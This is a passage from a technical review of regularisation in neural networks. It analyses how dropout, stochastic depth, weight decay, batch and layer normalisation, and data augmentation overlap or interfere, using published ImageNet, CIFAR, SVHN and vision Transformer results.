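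The gains from dropout and stronger weight decay do not add up in either ResNet-50 or ResNet-200. ResNet-50 with weak decay and no dropout has an accuracy of 82.3 per cent. Dropout alone adds 0.4 points and stronger decay alone adds 0.1, so additive gains would give 82.8. The actual accuracy with both is 82.2, which is 0.6 points lower. For ResNet-200, additive gains would give 85.8, but the actual accuracy is 85.3.

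The gains are therefore less than additive, and in ResNet-50 either change alone does better than both together. This resembles the earlier example in which two methods shrank one coefficient too far, but here a small joint gain remained after retuning.

Other regularisers also overlap with weight decay. In ResNet-50, augmentation and label smoothing had already reduced the benefit of stronger decay from 1.0 points to 0.1 before dropout reduced it further. Bello and colleagues' explanation is that the network becomes over-regularised unless weight decay is lowered as other regularisers are added. They also cite evidence that augmentation alone shrinks the weights, which leaves less for weight decay to do. Gouk and colleagues found a similar effect from dropout in most layers of their VGG network.

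The large overlap is still surprising, because dropout acts only on the last features while weight decay shrinks weights throughout the network. Evidently, methods can interfere with each other without restraining the same weights, as also happened with the two L2 penalties in Peng and colleagues' text network.

Bello and colleagues don't give the spread between runs, so we can only estimate how far to trust differences of a few tenths of a point. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for one of its ImageNet networks. If the residual networks vary as much, the shortfalls of 0.6 and 0.5 points are about four times their standard error, and dropout's gain of 0.3 points is about three times its standard error.

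The choice of test images adds further uncertainty. A gain of 0.3 points is only 75 of the 25,000 held-out images. If exactly one of the two networks is right on a tenth of the images, sampling of the test images alone gives the difference between them a standard error of 0.2 points. The team also used these images to choose its settings. The overlap is therefore better established than the gain that remains after retuning.

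Two values of weight decay are also too few to find the best one. Without dropout, the best decay may lie between the two values or above them, and with dropout it may lie below both. Either could change the 0.3-point gain. The team didn't train a network without weight decay, so the experiment measures only the effect of increasing decay in a network that already has some. It doesn't measure how much of dropout's gain on an unpenalised network remains once decay is added.

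### Adding one method at a time

Bello and colleagues also built their recipe for ResNet-200 step by step. These accuracies are again averages of two runs, measured on ImageNet's usual validation set of 50,000 images.

| Change | Difference | Accuracy after the change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe, 90 passes | | 79.0 |
| Learning rate follows a cosine curve | +0.3 | 79.3 |
| 350 passes | −0.5 | 78.8 |
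| Running average of the weights | +0.3 | 79.1 |
| Label smoothing | +1.3 | 80.4 |
| Stochastic depth | +0.2 | 80.6 |
| RandAugment | +0.4 | 81.0 |
| Dropout | −0.3 | 80.7 |
| Weaker weight decay | +1.5 | 82.2 |

Adding dropout and then weakening the weight decay improves the recipe by 1.2 points in total, although the result after the first step alone would suggest that dropout harms this network. We can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from each change, because it has no result for weaker decay without dropout.

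The factorial test, which tried two decays for each recipe, included the same change in weight decay and also favoured the weaker setting, but by much less. With augmentation, label smoothing, dropout and stochastic depth all in place, weaker decay raised ResNet-200's accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 here. The two experiments used different test images, but the 1.3-point gap equals 650 images on the validation set, too many for chance to be a likely explanation. Small differences in architecture may be responsible.

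The difference in each row also depends on the order of the steps. Longer training lowered accuracy by half a point because the network overfitted, and Bello and colleagues report that it helped only once the regularisers were in place. For a video-classification network they used a different order, with dropout first. Dropout raised accuracy by 1.0 points, from 73.4 to 74.4 per cent, stochastic depth later added 1.2, and lowering the weight decay after that added only 0.2. Dropout may have looked better on video partly because no other new regularisers were in place yet, though the task and data were different too.

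### Stochastic depth on CIFAR, SVHN and ImageNet

Stochastic depth added only 0.2 points in the step-by-step recipe, but its original gains on CIFAR were much larger. Huang and colleagues compared residual networks with and without stochastic depth, using 110 layers on CIFAR and 152 on SVHN and ImageNet. All the networks had batch normalisation, and the CIFAR networks had a weight decay of 0.0001. The table gives errors in per cent.

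| Data | Without stochastic depth | With stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.41 | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 13.63 | 11.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.76 | 24.98 |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 44.74 | 37.8 |
| SVHN | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| ImageNet, 90 passes | 23.06 | 23.38 |
| ImageNet, 120 passes | 21.78 | 21.98 |

On CIFAR the improvements are far larger than the sampling error. For CIFAR-100 with augmentation, the paper's text gives a baseline of 27.22 instead of 27.76, which would reduce the gain from 2.8 points to 2.2. The SVHN difference is about 13 images out of 26,000, which could easily be chance. On ImageNet, stochastic depth slightly increased the error for the same number of passes.

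Huang and colleagues suggest that a 152-layer network may be too small to benefit from stochastic depth on ImageNet, since they found on CIFAR-10 that a network must be deep enough for the method to help much. In a 1,202-layer network, stochastic depth lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 6.67 to 4.91 per cent. That network had a higher error than the 110-layer one when both were trained without stochastic depth, but a lower error when both were trained with it.

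The networks that showed these gains also used weight decay, so weight decay evidently doesn't make stochastic depth redundant on CIFAR. But Huang and colleagues used a single decay strength throughout, which they took, along with the other settings, from an earlier training setup for networks without stochastic depth. Judging by the later ResNet results, a weaker decay might have made the gains larger. Without results at other strengths, we can't say whether the two methods' gains are additive.

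Huang and colleagues tried ordinary dropout with various drop rates in the same 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found practically no improvement.

Huang and colleagues found that making the blocks' survival probability fall linearly towards the last block consistently beat keeping it uniform, while Hayou and Ayed found the reverse. Their results seem to conflict, probably because they held different things equal. Huang and colleagues gave the last block the same survival probability under both schedules. If that probability is 0.5, the linear schedule keeps 75 per cent of the blocks on average and the uniform one keeps 50 per cent, so the uniform schedule skips twice as many.

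Hayou and Ayed compared schedules that keep the same average share of blocks. Their figures also fit Huang and colleagues' result, because the uniform schedule that kept 50 per cent of blocks on average did worse on CIFAR-10 than the linear one that kept 70 or 80 per cent.

### Dropout inside the blocks of wide residual networks

Dropout works very differently on the two paths of a residual block, the shortcut that carries the unchanged input and the branch that computes the correction. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a network with dropout on the shortcut at a rate of 0.5 failed to reach a good solution on CIFAR-10.

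The shortcuts form a chain from the first block to the last, so the effects of applying dropout to them accumulate. At a drop rate of 0.5, a value has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten shortcuts in a row. Stochastic depth avoids this problem because it removes only the residual branch and keeps the shortcut.

In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) put dropout between the two convolutional layers of each residual branch. Their networks have fewer layers than the usual residual networks but several times as many filters in each layer. They used batch normalisation and a weight decay of 0.0005, and chose drop rates of 0.3 on CIFAR and 0.4 on SVHN by cross-validation. They augmented the CIFAR images with flips and small shifts but didn't augment SVHN.

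The table gives test errors in per cent, without and with dropout, from the first version of the paper. "Width" is the number of filters relative to an ordinary residual network.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, width 4 | 5.37 → 5.55 | 24.53 → 25.76 | 1.85 → 1.64 |
| 28 layers, width 10 | 4.17 → 4.39 | 20.50 → 20.04 | not reported |
| 52 layers, width 1 | 6.83 → 6.76 | 29.88 → 28.23 | 2.08 → 1.70 |

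Dropout raised the error in three of the eight comparisons, although Zagoruyko and Komodakis describe its gains as consistent. The largest increase was 1.2 points, for the 16-layer network on CIFAR-100. They suggest that this network, with nearly three million parameters, has too few to benefit from dropout. That explanation doesn't fit their results for the 52-layer network, which has under a million parameters, judging by the sizes they give for similar networks. Dropout lowered its error by 1.65 points.

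Chance better explains at least some of these differences, because the CIFAR results without dropout appear to come from single runs. In the final version of the paper, the CIFAR figures are medians of five runs, and dropout does worse in only one comparison. Gouk and colleagues later measured a gain of 0.44 points from dropout in a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, close to the 0.46 points here for the 28-layer network. Dropout's effect on CIFAR is therefore probably small and may depend on the network.

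The SVHN gains are more convincing. Dropout cut errors by 11 per cent in the 16-layer network and 18 per cent in the 52-layer one, and the second reduction is about three times its standard error. Zagoruyko and Komodakis attribute the larger effect on SVHN to the lack of data augmentation. Without dropout, the training loss on SVHN fell very low, which fits their view that those networks were overfitting.

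They also noticed a possible link between dropout and weight decay. After the learning rate was first cut, the training loss and validation error suddenly rose and stayed high until the next cut. Dropout partly removed this rise in most cases. They first suspected the running averages in batch normalisation, but the final version of the paper attributes the rise to weight decay.

If that is correct, dropout can offset a side effect of weight decay, so the two together might do better than their separate gains predict. This would work against the overlap in the ImageNet tests. However, Zagoruyko and Komodakis used only one strength of weight decay for the results in the table, so we can't tell from them whether dropout helps more when weight decay is stronger.

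### The vision Transformer grid

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, tested combinations of regularisers much more systematically. For vision Transformers (ViTs), the team crossed three choices:

- no dropout or stochastic depth, or both together. The drop rate was 0.1, and the chance of skipping a layer rose to 0.1 at the last one
- seven levels of augmentation, from none to strong
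- a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.03.

This gives 2 × 7 × 2 = 28 combinations. The team applied them to networks of about 6 million to 330 million parameters, including some that begin with a small residual network. They trained on the standard ImageNet-1k and on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images and 21,000 classes. Thirty passes through the larger set take about as much computation as 300 through the smaller one, so the team could vary the amount of data while keeping the length of training about the same. They also trained for 300 passes on the larger set.

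The decay values are much larger than the 0.0001 used in the residual networks, but the optimiser multiplies them by the learning rate, which peaks at 0.001. At that peak, each step shrinks the weights by 0.01 per cent under the stronger decay and by 0.003 per cent under the weaker one. If nothing else changed the weights, 300 passes through ImageNet-1k would reduce them to about 1 per cent of their starting values under the stronger decay and about 24 per cent under the weaker one.

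On ImageNet-1k, every kind of augmentation or regularisation gave better results than using neither. On ImageNet-21k, almost all of them reduced accuracy when training lasted 30 passes over the data, except in the largest networks. With 300 passes, they helped more of the networks but still harmed the smaller ones.

Those comparisons mix augmentation with dropout and stochastic depth. To separate them, Steiner and colleagues subtracted each network's best result without dropout and stochastic depth from its best result with the pair. This is fairer than adding the pair to a fixed recipe, because each result can use the augmentation that suits it. On ImageNet-21k, the pair almost always reduced accuracy and helped only the largest networks. Most of the improvement from regularising the longer runs must therefore have come from augmentation. Overall, the pair mainly helped large networks, and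 only in long training runs.

After training on ImageNet-21k, one of their networks, ViT-B/32, had an accuracy of 41.6 per cent without augmentation or regularisation. Heavy augmentation with a drop rate of 0.1 was too much regularisation and gave only 43.5 per cent, while the combination that the team recommends gave 47.7 per cent.

The grid results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that dropout throughout training seriously harmed a tiny vision Transformer on ImageNet that already had augmentation. Steiner and colleagues found that every kind of regularisation helped on ImageNet-1k, but they were comparing against networks with no augmentation, which are much easier to improve on.

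Dropout and stochastic depth always appear together in the grid, so we can't tell from it which of them helped or harmed. In earlier experiments, the researchers had found that using both at 0.1 was the best setting, but a setting that is good on average may still be wrong for a particular network.

One could in principle use the grid to answer the question about weight decay too, since it contains every combination of the pair with the two decays, at seven levels of augmentation. Steiner and colleagues included two decays because Bello and colleagues had found that stronger regularisation may require less decay. But they don't separate the two values when they discuss their results, so it remains unclear whether the same trade-off holds in vision Transformers. Steiner and colleagues have released more than 50,000 trained models, which others may be able to use to check this.

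### Stochastic depth without dropout

*DeiT III*, by Touvron and colleagues, compares the settings of five ImageNet training recipes. The original vision Transformer recipe used dropout without stochastic depth, and Steiner and colleagues used both. The other three recipes use stochastic depth without dropout. They are DeiT (an earlier Transformer recipe by Touvron and others), a ResNet-50 recipe, and the *DeiT III* recipe itself.

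Touvron and colleagues sharply increase the probability of skipping a layer as networks get larger. They used these rates when training for 400 epochs on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Probability of skipping a layer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 5.7 | 0 |
| ViT-S | 22.0 | 0 |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | 0.1 |
| ViT-L | 304.4 | 0.4 |
| ViT-H | 632.1 | 0.5 |

Every layer in a network has the same stochastic depth rate, as in the uniform schedule that Hayou and Ayed recommend. On the larger ImageNet-21k, the rate for ViT-L falls to 0.3 and the other networks' rates stay the same. The two smallest networks use no stochastic depth, which fits Steiner and colleagues' finding that regularisation mainly helps large networks. A single rate for all sizes, such as the 0.1 in the grid, may be too high for the small networks and too low for the large ones.

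*DeiT III* leaves out dropout without testing what it would have added. Its ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-1k, reached 83.1 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for the one in Steiner and colleagues' grid, but many other settings changed as well. In Touvron and colleagues' tests on ViT-B, none of which involved dropout, a different loss function added 1.3 points, simpler augmentation 0.4, a learned scaling of each layer's output 0.3, and a hundred more passes through the training data 0.2. These changes account for 2.2 of the 3.3 points, and other differences between the recipes could account for the rest.

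For longer training, Touvron and colleagues raise the weight decay from 0.02 to 0.05 and increase the probability of skipping a layer by 0.05 for every 200 extra passes. With 800 passes instead of 400, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 83.1 to 83.7 per cent.

This looks like the opposite of the advice from the ResNet experiments, which was to reduce one regulariser when increasing another. The two are compatible if the right total amount of regularisation depends on how easily the network overfits. Bello and colleagues kept the length of training fixed in their factorial test, so adding dropout could take the total past its best value. More training passes give a network more opportunity to overfit, which raises the best total, so stochastic depth and weight decay can both increase. Touvron and colleagues changed weight decay, stochastic depth and the number of passes together, so their result fits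 this explanation but doesn't test it.

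## Why dropout adds less beside convolutions, batch normalisation and data augmentation

Dropout in the convolutional networks of 2014 came with error reductions of 14 to 35 per cent, the largest on SVHN. In the residual networks of the following years, it often changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Three features of these later networks each reduce the benefit of dropout: they consist almost entirely of convolutional layers, use batch normalisation throughout and usually train on augmented images.

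### Neighbouring activations

In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Two neighbouring activations come from overlapping patches of the image, so they carry much the same information. If dropout removes one, the next layer can still get that information from the other. Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018) argue in *DropBlock* that this is why dropout does little in convolutional layers.

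The formulas for linear regression give a rough idea of how much it matters whether features are dropped independently or together. At p = 0.9, dropout shrinks the weight of a single feature to 90 per cent of its least-squares value. If 49 identical features, as in a 7 × 7 patch of a feature map, are dropped independently, their combined weight stays at 99.8 per cent. If all 49 are dropped together, they act as one feature and their combined weight falls to 90 per cent. Neighbouring features in a real network are similar but not identical, so the actual difference is smaller.

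DropBlock therefore removes whole squares of activations. It picks random centres in each feature map and sets the square around each centre to zero. For a map of side s and squares of side b, the probability of picking a given centre is

$$\gamma = \frac{1-p}{b^2} \cdot \frac{s^2}{(s-b+1)^2}.$$

The second factor is needed because every square must fit inside the map. With p = 0.9, b = 7 and s = 14, γ is 0.00625. There are 64 possible centres, so a map loses 0.4 squares on average. Each square covers a quarter of the map, so the average loss is 10 per cent, ignoring overlaps. About two thirds of the maps lose nothing. With b = 1 the method is ordinary dropout, and with b = s it removes whole maps, like the earlier SpatialDropout.

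Ghiasi and colleagues compared these methods in a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, with three runs each.

| Added to ResNet-50 | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.51 | |
| Dropout | 76.80 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 77.17 | 0.66 |
| SpatialDropout | 77.41 | 0.90 |
| DropBlock | 78.13 | 1.62 |
| DropBlock and label smoothing | 78.35 | 1.84 |

Dropout did help, since its gain was several times the spread between runs, but DropBlock helped more than five times as much. The two differed in more than the size of the squares. Dropout was applied only to the convolutional branches, while DropBlock also acted on the shortcuts, and its drop rate rose gradually from zero during training. But when the team varied the size of the squares with these choices held fixed, larger squares generally did better than single activations.

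The gains from DropBlock and label smoothing are less than additive. Together they reached 78.35 per cent, 0.44 points below the 78.79 per cent that additive gains would have given, even though the combined model trained for slightly longer. Ghiasi and colleagues kept the default weight decay throughout, so their experiment does not show how DropBlock's gain depends on weight decay.

They also switched DropBlock on at test time to see what each network could tolerate. The network trained by dropping single activations and the one trained by dropping 7 × 7 squares both coped well when single activations disappeared. When squares disappeared, the network trained on single activations lost accuracy faster than the one trained on squares. This supports the view that ordinary dropout leaves a convolutional network dependent on whole regions of the image.

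DropBlock, which drops square blocks of units together, still has some of dropout's limits. *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout* (2019) finds that applying DropBlock to the last hidden layer is equivalent to adding a penalty that falls to zero as the layer's width grows without limit.

### The noise in batch normalisation

Batch normalisation standardises activations over each mini-batch, so an image's activations depend on which other images are in its batch. This adds noise to training, as dropout does.

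In an experiment in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning* (2018), calculating batch normalisation's mean and variance over 1,024 images reduced its noise and worsened validation loss and accuracy. Each update still used 32 images, so a change in mini-batch noise can't explain the result. The effect was not very strong, possibly because batch normalisation in a convolutional layer also averages over all positions in the image, which already removes much of the noise.

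If the two kinds of noise overlap, dropout should help more when batches are large. Consistent with this, Garbin, Zhu and Marques (2020), in *Dropout vs. batch normalization*, cite a study in which dropout was useful after batch normalisation layers with batches of at least 256 examples and a drop rate of only 0.125. In their own convolutional networks, batch normalisation raised accuracy and dropout lowered it.

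### Variance shift

Overlapping noise should only make dropout less useful, so a drop in accuracy needs a different explanation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, trace the drop to the way dropout and batch normalisation change between training and test.

Let a unit's output x have mean c and variance v, and suppose that dropout with rescaling comes directly before batch normalisation. In training, the normalisation layer receives rx/p, where r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is still c. Because r² = r, its second moment is

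$$E\left[\frac{r^2x^2}{p^2}\right] = \frac{p\,(c^2+v)}{p^2} = \frac{c^2+v}{p}.$$

Subtracting the squared mean gives the training variance, (c² + v)/p − c². At test time dropout is off, the second moment is just c² + v, and the variance is v. The ratio of test variance to training variance is therefore

$$\frac{v}{\frac{1}{p}(c^2+v) - c^2}.$$

Suppose a unit outputs 1 or 3 equally often, so that c = 2 and v = 1. With dropout at p = 0.5, the four equally likely values are 0, 0, 2 and 6. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 6. At test time, batch normalisation uses running averages stored during training, so it subtracts 2 and divides by √6, or about 2.45. The outputs 1 and 3 become −0.41 and 0.41, whereas correct normalisation would give −1 and 1. Later layers were trained on inputs with a variance of 1 but now receive inputs with a variance of 1/6. In a deep network, such errors can build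 up from layer to layer.

More often, a layer of weights stands between dropout and the next batch normalisation. The shift is then usually milder, because each unit adds up many inputs. If the inputs have mean zero and a correlation of ρ with one another, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1+\rho(D-1)}{\frac{1}{p}+\rho(D-1)}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

The masks are independent, so their noise partly averages out in the sum, while the variation that the inputs share does not. D measures how much the weights reinforce one another rather than cancel. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured an average D of 2.9 in a 110-layer residual network and 52.7 in a wide residual network. If ρ is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the ratio is 0.54 for the first network and 0.86 for the second. This may explain why Zagoruyko and Komodakis could use dropout in wide residual networks without much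 harm.

Width helps only if training gives a unit's weights a nonzero average. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, point out that starting weights usually average zero, in which case D stays near 1 at any width. They varied the width from 128 to 2,048 units and found that it made little difference for such weights.

### How much of the harm the shift explains

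Li and colleagues tested four kinds of network with dropout in each block, placed either directly before the block's last batch normalisation or before its last convolution. After training, they also ran the training images through the network with dropout off and recalculated the stored means and variances, leaving the weights unchanged. The table gives CIFAR-100 test errors in per cent at a drop rate of 0.5, averaged over five runs.

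| Network | No dropout | Before normalisation | The same, recalculated | Before convolution | The same, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 23.73 | 32.45 | 26.57 | 25.50 | 25.20 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 17.78 | 19.04 | 18.24 | 19.33 | 19.09 |
| WRN-28-10 | 19.17 | 21.08 | 20.70 | 19.48 | 19.15 |
| DenseNet-BC | 22.58 | 31.45 | 26.98 | 25.00 | 23.92 |

Recalculation lowered the error in every case, which is good evidence that the shift does damage. When dropout came directly before normalisation, recalculation removed about two thirds of the harm in PreResNet and half in DenseNet. When dropout came before the convolution, recalculation removed only about a sixth of the harm in PreResNet and ResNeXt. Some of the remaining harm may come from too much regularisation. PreResNet and DenseNet have fewer than two million parameters each, and dropping half of the activations in every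 block is a large loss for networks this small.

*Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) had already described the mismatch and used the same correction for the variances. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 without augmentation, the correction lowered the error from 22.65 to 22.17 per cent at a drop rate of 0.2, and from 23.91 to 22.48 per cent at 0.3. It helped more at the higher rate, as the formula predicts.

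The simplest way to avoid the shift is to put dropout after the last batch normalisation layer, just before the softmax. Li and colleagues found that a drop rate of 0.2 there lowered ImageNet errors by about 0.2 points in three large networks, for example from 21.70 to 21.48 per cent in ResNet-200. On CIFAR-10, the best of four drop rates improved each network by 0.05 to 0.13 points. The largest gain on CIFAR-100 was 0.7 points, for DenseNet at a rate of 0.1, but at 0.5 the same network did 0.9 points worse than without dropout. Moving dropout removes most of the harm, but because the gains are still small, the conflict with batch normalisation can't be the only reason dropout adds little to these networks.

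Li and colleagues also replaced dropout with milder noise, multiplying each activation by a random factor between 1 − β and 1 + β. They describe this as more stable because the variance hardly shifts between training and testing, but it shifts less because the method adds less noise. When activations average zero, the shift depends only on the variance of the random factor. At β = 0.1 that variance is 0.003, and the test variance of the activations is 99.7 per cent of the training variance. For dropout at a rate of 0.1, the corresponding figures are 0.111 and 90 per cent. Even β = 0.5 adds only as much noise as a drop rate of about 0.08.

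Kim and colleagues recommend placing dropout inside the residual branch, after its last batch normalisation and before its last layer of weights. The shortcut then dilutes the variance shift before the next normalisation. For example, if the branch has a variance of 2 in training and 1 at test, the ratio of test to training variance is 0.5. Adding an independent shortcut with a variance of 3 raises the totals to 5 and 4, and the ratio to 0.8. They report that dropout placed this way improved accuracy on data sets including CIFAR and ImageNet. The drop rate still matters, because the second position in Li and colleagues' PreResNet follows the same rule, and a rate of 0.5 did harm there.

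### Layer normalisation in Transformers

Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics from the activations of a single token (or image patch). It does the same calculation in training and at test time, as *Understanding the Failure of Batch Normalization for Transformers in NLP* (2022) notes. Because it stores no variance from training, the fault that Li and colleagues found can't occur in the same form.

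*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropout before normalisation still causes a related mismatch. The paper analyses a form of normalisation common in current language models, which divides a token's activations by their root mean square. If all the activations equal 1, the root mean square at test time is 1 and normalisation changes nothing. In training with a drop rate of 0.5, half the activations become 0 and half become 2, so the root mean square rises to 1.41. The normalised values are then 0 and 1.41, with an average of 0.71. The next layer therefore receives a smaller mean in training than at test time, whereas with batch normalisation the variance differed.

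In a real Transformer, dropout usually acts on the output of one layer before the shortcut is added. If this output supplies a share κ of the total's mean square, the mean in training is smaller than at test time by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\kappa\,\frac{q}{1-q}}}.$$

With κ = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the mean falls by about half a per cent, but with κ = 0.5 and q = 0.3 it falls by 9 per cent. Moving dropout to just after the normalisation keeps the mean the same, but the variance is still higher in training. Vasylenko and colleagues propose a corrected form of dropout that approximately preserves both the mean and the variance.

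The experiments compared dropout before and after normalisation in Transformers with 400 million parameters, trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens. On longer texts, dropout before normalisation did worse than no dropout on two of the three measures, while dropout after normalisation did better on all three. Because these texts were longer than any in training, the results don't establish that the mismatch does much harm at ordinary lengths. Weight decay also worsened performance on long texts, but the experiments never combined it with dropout.

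### Data augmentation in place of both regularisers

Data augmentation overlaps with dropout because both make it harder to fit chance patterns in the training set. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, argue that augmentation does this better because it uses knowledge about images. For example, flipping a photograph of a cat produces another plausible one, while dropout and weight decay restrict the network without using any such knowledge.

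They trained three convolutional networks, All-CNN, a wide residual network (WRN) and DenseNet, both with and without the combination of dropout and weight decay. All-CNN is a plain network with 1.3 million parameters in its CIFAR version, and WRN has about 36 million. "Light" augmentation flips images and shifts them by up to a tenth of their size. "Heavier" augmentation also rotates, stretches and shears them and changes their contrast and brightness. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for All-CNN and WRN, first with neither dropout nor weight decay and then with both.

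| Network and data | No augmentation | Light | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.53 → 90.04 | 93.26 → 93.26 | 93.55 → 93.08 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 57.99 → 66.50 | 69.26 → 70.85 | 71.25 → 70.59 |
| All-CNN, ImageNet | 56.53 → 58.09 | 63.79 → 63.35 | 61.37 → 60.15 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 89.56 → 91.44 | 94.71 → 95.01 | 95.47 → 95.60 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 68.16 → 71.67 | 77.08 → 77.58 | 77.30 → 76.96 |
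| WRN, ImageNet | 61.29 → 54.67 | 69.80 → 68.84 | 69.30 → 66.82 |

Without augmentation, dropout and weight decay together raised accuracy in five of the six cases, by 1.6 to 8.5 points. With light augmentation, the largest gain was 1.6 points, and with heavier augmentation the pair lowered accuracy in five cases. The relative reduction in error also shrank for All-CNN on CIFAR-10, from 36 per cent without augmentation to zero with light augmentation, so measuring in points does not fully explain the overlap.

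Hernández-García and König conclude that data augmentation alone can provide the benefit of both dropout and weight decay. Their CIFAR results largely support this. With the best augmentation level for each method, All-CNN is more accurate with augmentation alone. Adding the two regularisers improves WRN by only 0.13 and 0.28 points, less than the sampling error.

The learning rates suited the regularised networks, as in the two researchers' earlier study, *Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* In that study, the researchers found that a higher learning rate worked better without regularisation or augmentation, which strengthens their conclusion. But they didn't adjust the drop rate or weight decay for heavier augmentation or for ImageNet, where training lasted only 20 to 25 passes, and this put the regularised networks at a disadvantage.

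The same problem appears when the architecture changes. Adding three layers to All-CNN lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.26 to 85.04 per cent with dropout, weight decay and light augmentation, but raised it slightly without dropout and weight decay. The researchers see this as an advantage of augmentation, which needs no retuning when the architecture changes. That is a practical advantage, but the test doesn't establish that well-tuned dropout would have failed in the deeper network.

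### Dropout without weight decay

The main comparison also removes dropout and weight decay together. In an appendix, Hernández-García and König add CIFAR results for dropout without weight decay, and repeat the tests without batch normalisation (except for one layer near the output of WRN). Subtracting the accuracy with neither regulariser from the accuracy with dropout alone gives the effect of dropout in percentage points.

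| Network and data | Batch normalisation | No augmentation | Light | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | No | +15.61 | +1.91 | +0.70 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | Yes | −6.54 | −16.06 | −5.26 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | No | +21.93 | +5.01 | −3.06 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | Yes | −5.60 | +0.45 | −0.69 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | No | +3.93 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | Yes | +1.91 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
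| WRN, CIFAR-100 | No | +6.95 | −0.65 | −1.73 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | Yes | +3.15 | +0.34 | +0.17 |

Dropout helped most in networks with neither batch normalisation nor augmentation. In WRN, batch normalisation halved the gain, and light augmentation removed almost all of it. These results give the clearest evidence that dropout's benefit overlaps with those of batch normalisation and augmentation, because dropout is the only regulariser that changes within each comparison.

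The large drops in accuracy in All-CNN with batch normalisation are consistent with a variance shift. Hernández-García and König added batch normalisation to the original All-CNN, which had none, and kept drop rates of up to 0.5, so every dropout layer had a normalisation layer somewhere after it. But they didn't recalculate the stored variances. Adding weight decay also raised accuracy with light augmentation from 77.20 to 93.26 per cent, which the variance shift doesn't obviously explain. An unstable training run may have caused part of the drop.

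In WRN with batch normalisation, adding weight decay to dropout had no measurable effect on accuracy. The changes ranged from −0.51 to +0.36 points, about the size of the sampling error. The study includes no networks with weight decay alone, so we can't tell whether weight decay would have provided the same gain without dropout.

### Further training of pretrained networks

Adding dropout when a pretrained network is trained further can lower its scores. Vasylenko and colleagues trained SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters, on another billion tokens, using texts of about 4,000 tokens. On RULER, which tests how well a model uses long texts, it scored 83.5 at that length without dropout. With their corrected dropout, it scored 80.4 at a drop rate of 0.1 and 77.8 at 0.3. They suspect that the model unlearns some behaviour as it adapts to dropout. Rates of 0.1 and 0.2 did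 no harm on ordinary short tests.

At twice the training length, the order was reversed. SmolLM3 scored 1.1 without dropout, and 45.2 and 54.3 at the same two drop rates. Dropout didn't always lower scores at the training length either, since a drop rate of 0.2 raised the score of Mamba2, a language model that isn't a Transformer, from 42.2 to 50.9. Both experiments continued training on large amounts of text, so their results may not apply well to fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled examples, where overfitting is a greater danger.

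## How data, network size and repeated passes change the gain

On MNIST, dropout helped most with training sets of intermediate size, even though small data sets are the easiest to overfit. Srivastava and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units on random subsets of between 100 and 50,000 digits. They used their usual keep probabilities, 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs. Dropout brought no improvement with 100 or 500 digits. With more digits, the gain grew up to a point and then declined.

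### Why the gain peaks in the middle

The gain declines at the upper end because an ordinary network overfits less when data is plentiful, so dropout has less to correct. At the lower end, Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the network has enough parameters to overfit despite dropout's noise. It has about 4 million weights, or 40,000 per training digit in the smallest subset and 80 in the largest.

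The formula for the dropout penalty fits this explanation, because a classifier's penalty is tiny when its predictions are confident. If nearly every thinned network confidently identifies all 100 training digits, the average dropout loss is close to zero and its gradients hardly change the weights. These networks can still misclassify new digits, and averaging them doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

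Zhao (2021), in *Regularization Effect of Dropout*, repeated the experiment but had to choose several settings that the 2014 paper leaves out, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Using ten samples for each size, Zhao found the same pattern, with dropout clearly lowering test error in a middle range of sizes and doing little at either end.

Zhao also trained a network to separate two overlapping clouds of artificial data points. With ten inputs per point, dropout again failed to help at both extremes of data set size. With two inputs, the pattern was weaker, and 500 examples were enough to remove dropout's benefit. What counts as a small data set therefore depends on the task. In the genetics problem, for example, dropout did far better than early stopping when there were fewer than 3,000 examples.

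In Zhao's experiments, a smaller generalisation gap did not always mean better test results. Dropout can narrow the gap just by raising the training error.

### Drop rate and width

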